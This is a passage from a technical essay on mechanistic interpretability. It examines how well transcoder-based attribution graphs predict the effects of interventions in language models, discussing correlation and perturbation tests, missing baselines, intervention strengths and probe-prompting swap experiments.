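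Even perfect agreement on all inputs wouldn't identify the mechanism. In a reply to comments on *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange says that a transcoder with features in only one layer can reproduce the output of the post's two-step toy circuit "always and everywhere" and still miss the middle step.

### Graph influence and the effects of removing features

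Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether one feature's influence on another in a graph predicts how the second changes when they remove the first. They used constrained patching to zero every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, from the layer it reads from through two layers later, and measured the relative change in each later feature's activation. The average Spearman correlation between influence and this change was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the features most strongly influenced in a graph tended to be the ones that changed most.

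This test could have failed, for example if features that were inactive on the prompt had switched on and compensated for the missing one. In the plots for three prompts, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

The 0.72 correlation is hard to interpret as a test of indirect effects because it also includes direct effects. A feature that reads from the residual stream just after the patched layers receives the direct effect almost automatically, so such pairs raise the correlation whatever the original MLPs do. A separate correlation for pairs with no direct edge would test the indirect effects, which the replacement model could get wrong.

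The comparison also ignores signs. Influence has no sign, so the researchers took the absolute value of each change. If a graph implied that one feature indirectly excites another, but in the original model the first inhibits the second, the pair could still count in the graph's favour.

### Responses of the whole internal state

In their broadest test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in activations. Because the two models agree without the disturbance, any difference afterwards comes from how they respond to it.

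The researchers perturbed one token position at a time in three ways: by adding a random direction to the residual stream, by adding a feature's encoder vector, or by changing a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the third most similar to what happens in normal use. A random direction may lie where the model is mostly inactive, and encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones and compared the resulting changes in the replacement model with those in the original model.

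One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. For the 10-million-feature transcoder, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across layers and types of disturbance.

The two numbers together show whether the response has the right size. If $c$ is the cosine similarity and $r$ is the length of the predicted change divided by that of the true change, the squared error relative to the true change is

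$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$ the error is 0.4, so the reported figures fit a predicted change that is about the right length but points about 37 degrees away from the true one. They also fit a predicted change 0.6 times as long as the true one, at the same angle. A model that predicted no change would have an error of 1. If the predicted change were twice as long as the true one and $c$ were still 0.8, the error would be higher, at 1.8.

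Errors of this kind do appear in later layers and compound from layer to layer, partly because the stored error terms can't respond to the intervention. The direction of the response becomes less accurate gradually, but the researchers describe the effect on its size as potentially catastrophic. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders' error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest of them it grew slightly faster over the following layers.

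#### What would a useless transcoder score?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing what a useless transcoder would score. To give an idea, the table compares the toy model's three transcoders from earlier on the embedding (2, 1), where the original answers "yes". The last column gives the cosine similarity between the original's and the replacement's changes in the final stream when the embedding becomes (3, 1).

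| Transcoder | Local model's logits | Answer without error terms | Cosine similarity of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the neurons | (6, 8) | "yes" | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary | (6, 8) | "no" | −0.50 |
| Always zero | (6, 8) | "no" | 0.55 |

The always-zero transcoder has no features and never responds to a disturbance, but it still scores 0.55 because the residual stream carries the disturbance forward without the MLPs. The same could happen in a language model if the researchers compared residual stream activations. For example, suppose a disturbance has length 1 and the next MLP adds a response of length 0.75 at right angles to it. A transcoder that never responded would have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an error of 0.36.

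This example doesn't show that the trained transcoders did no better than that. The researchers compared trained transcoders of different sizes and both designs. Their comparison shows which are better, but not how much better they are than a useless one. Repeating the test with an always-zero transcoder and one with random weights would supply the missing baseline.

### Why did the case studies succeed?

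The growing discrepancies seem at odds with the many interventions that changed the model's behaviour as expected from the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that several factors explain it. They describe the validation in their case studies as very coarse, and say that predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers after it. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a coarse level but could be improved substantially.

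The intervention tests are easier to pass because the researchers usually change a whole supernode and check whether other supernodes and the output move in the expected direction. If some features in the group have the wrong effect, the others can hide it.

They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect on the logit. Suppose a wrong hypothesis has a 10% chance of producing a noticeable effect at any given range. With ten independent ranges, it would have about a 65% chance of producing one in at least one range. Neighbouring ranges give similar results, so the actual increase would be smaller, but fixing the range in advance would avoid it.

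Many of the changes are also larger than any that occur naturally. Transcoder features are never negative, but the standard intervention multiplies their activations by −1. At that strength, suppressing "say _A" in the acronym example had only a minor effect on the logit, and the researchers saw a clear effect only at −5. They attribute this partly to the supernode having only one feature. That is reasonable, but if researchers can raise the strength until an effect appears, a wrong hypothesis has more chances to look right.

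*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* lists six ways in which experiments that remove parts of a model often differ. In three circuits from earlier research, these differences strongly affected the scores for how well a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour.

Freezing attention in both models removes another source of disagreement, since the original's attention patterns would otherwise respond to an intervention. It can also hide real effects. *Circuit Tracing* reports that freezing attention locks the model's answer to the multiple-choice question about World War II. Intervening on the "correct answer" features would therefore appear to do nothing, although those features are crucial when attention can respond.

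Some case-study results are still hard to explain away, particularly those where the graph implies that something should *not* change. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from Jordan's name. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other path, as expected if the paths are parallel. In the addition example, suppressing the final-digit features left the path that estimates the size of the sum mostly intact. Neither a strong intervention nor a favourable choice of layers would by itself change one path and leave the other alone.

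### Tests on open-weight models

Hanna and Ameisen separated direct effects from knock-on effects in Qwen-3 models. Their graphs imply that a planning feature such as "accountant" raises the probability of "an" partly through "say a/an" features. But the planning feature could also raise it directly, if its decoder vector happens to point towards "an". To test this, they changed the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker than when other features could respond. Setting the planning features to zero did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. So the direct effect, which the graph nearly guarantees, doesn't explain the result, and much of the planning features' effect depends on how other features respond.

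In the random baseline, setting random active features to zero occasionally harmed performance, but multiplying them never improved it. The drop after removing planning features is therefore weaker evidence than the improvement from multiplying them.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B with a public cross-layer transcoder and did not freeze attention. Probe prompting sorts a graph's features into labelled groups. They tested the labels by swapping one entity for another. For example, they suppressed the features for one state and its capital, amplified those for Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". A swap counted as a hit if the model's continuation contained the first token of the target answer.

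They repeated each swap with random features, matched for the number of features in each layer.

| Question | Swaps | Hits with labelled features | Hits with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

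The swaps use strong interventions. By default, the program multiplies the target's features by 20, and when a swap fails, it searches for a strength that works. It also tries seven combinations of features for the input, the intermediate step and the answer, and counts the best one. But the random features went through the same search, so the search alone can't explain a gap of 72 percentage points.

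A second baseline used the most influential features in the graph, chosen so that their total influence matched that of the labelled features. It succeeded on only 4.2% of the capital swaps. A feature can evidently have a large influence on the output without carrying the information that distinguishes Austin from another capital.

Some of the combinations include the answer's own features, such as "say Austin", whose decoder vectors raise the "Austin" logit directly. Amplifying those twentyfold should produce "Austin" whether or not the original model uses them. A hit that needs only the features for the city or state is stronger evidence, because the model still has to get from those to the capital. Birardi and Paulo also add the scaled decoder vectors to the residual stream at several later layers, which risks the double counting that constrained patching avoids. The swaps test groups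 of features and their labels, and are weaker evidence about individual edges in the graph.

These baselines use random features from a trained transcoder, and a random transcoder would be a stricter control. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Birardi and Paulo, found that sparse autoencoders can have similar interpretability scores and reconstruction errors on a trained transformer and on one with random weights. This suggests why such controls matter, since a score that barely changes when the model has learned nothing can't show that a feature belongs to what the model learned.

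Researchers can also compare a transcoder with a known mechanism. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien showed in 2023 how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some of its neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire built a graph for this sentence, took the most influential features, and calculated what they would contribute to the logits for about 100 starting years.

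The features were clearly relevant to the task, but some did not behave like the neurons. The strongest input to the "18" logit came from a feature that promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It can promote "62" even when the war began in 1790. Another contributes only when the starting year is between 06 and 14, and it promotes endings from about 10 to 30.

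Several such features could together produce the right behaviour. Goodfire also chose them using a single prompt, which would favour features specialized for years near 1711. But someone who read only the graph for 1711 could conclude that these features compare two years. Varying the starting year shows that at least one of them largely does not depend on that year.
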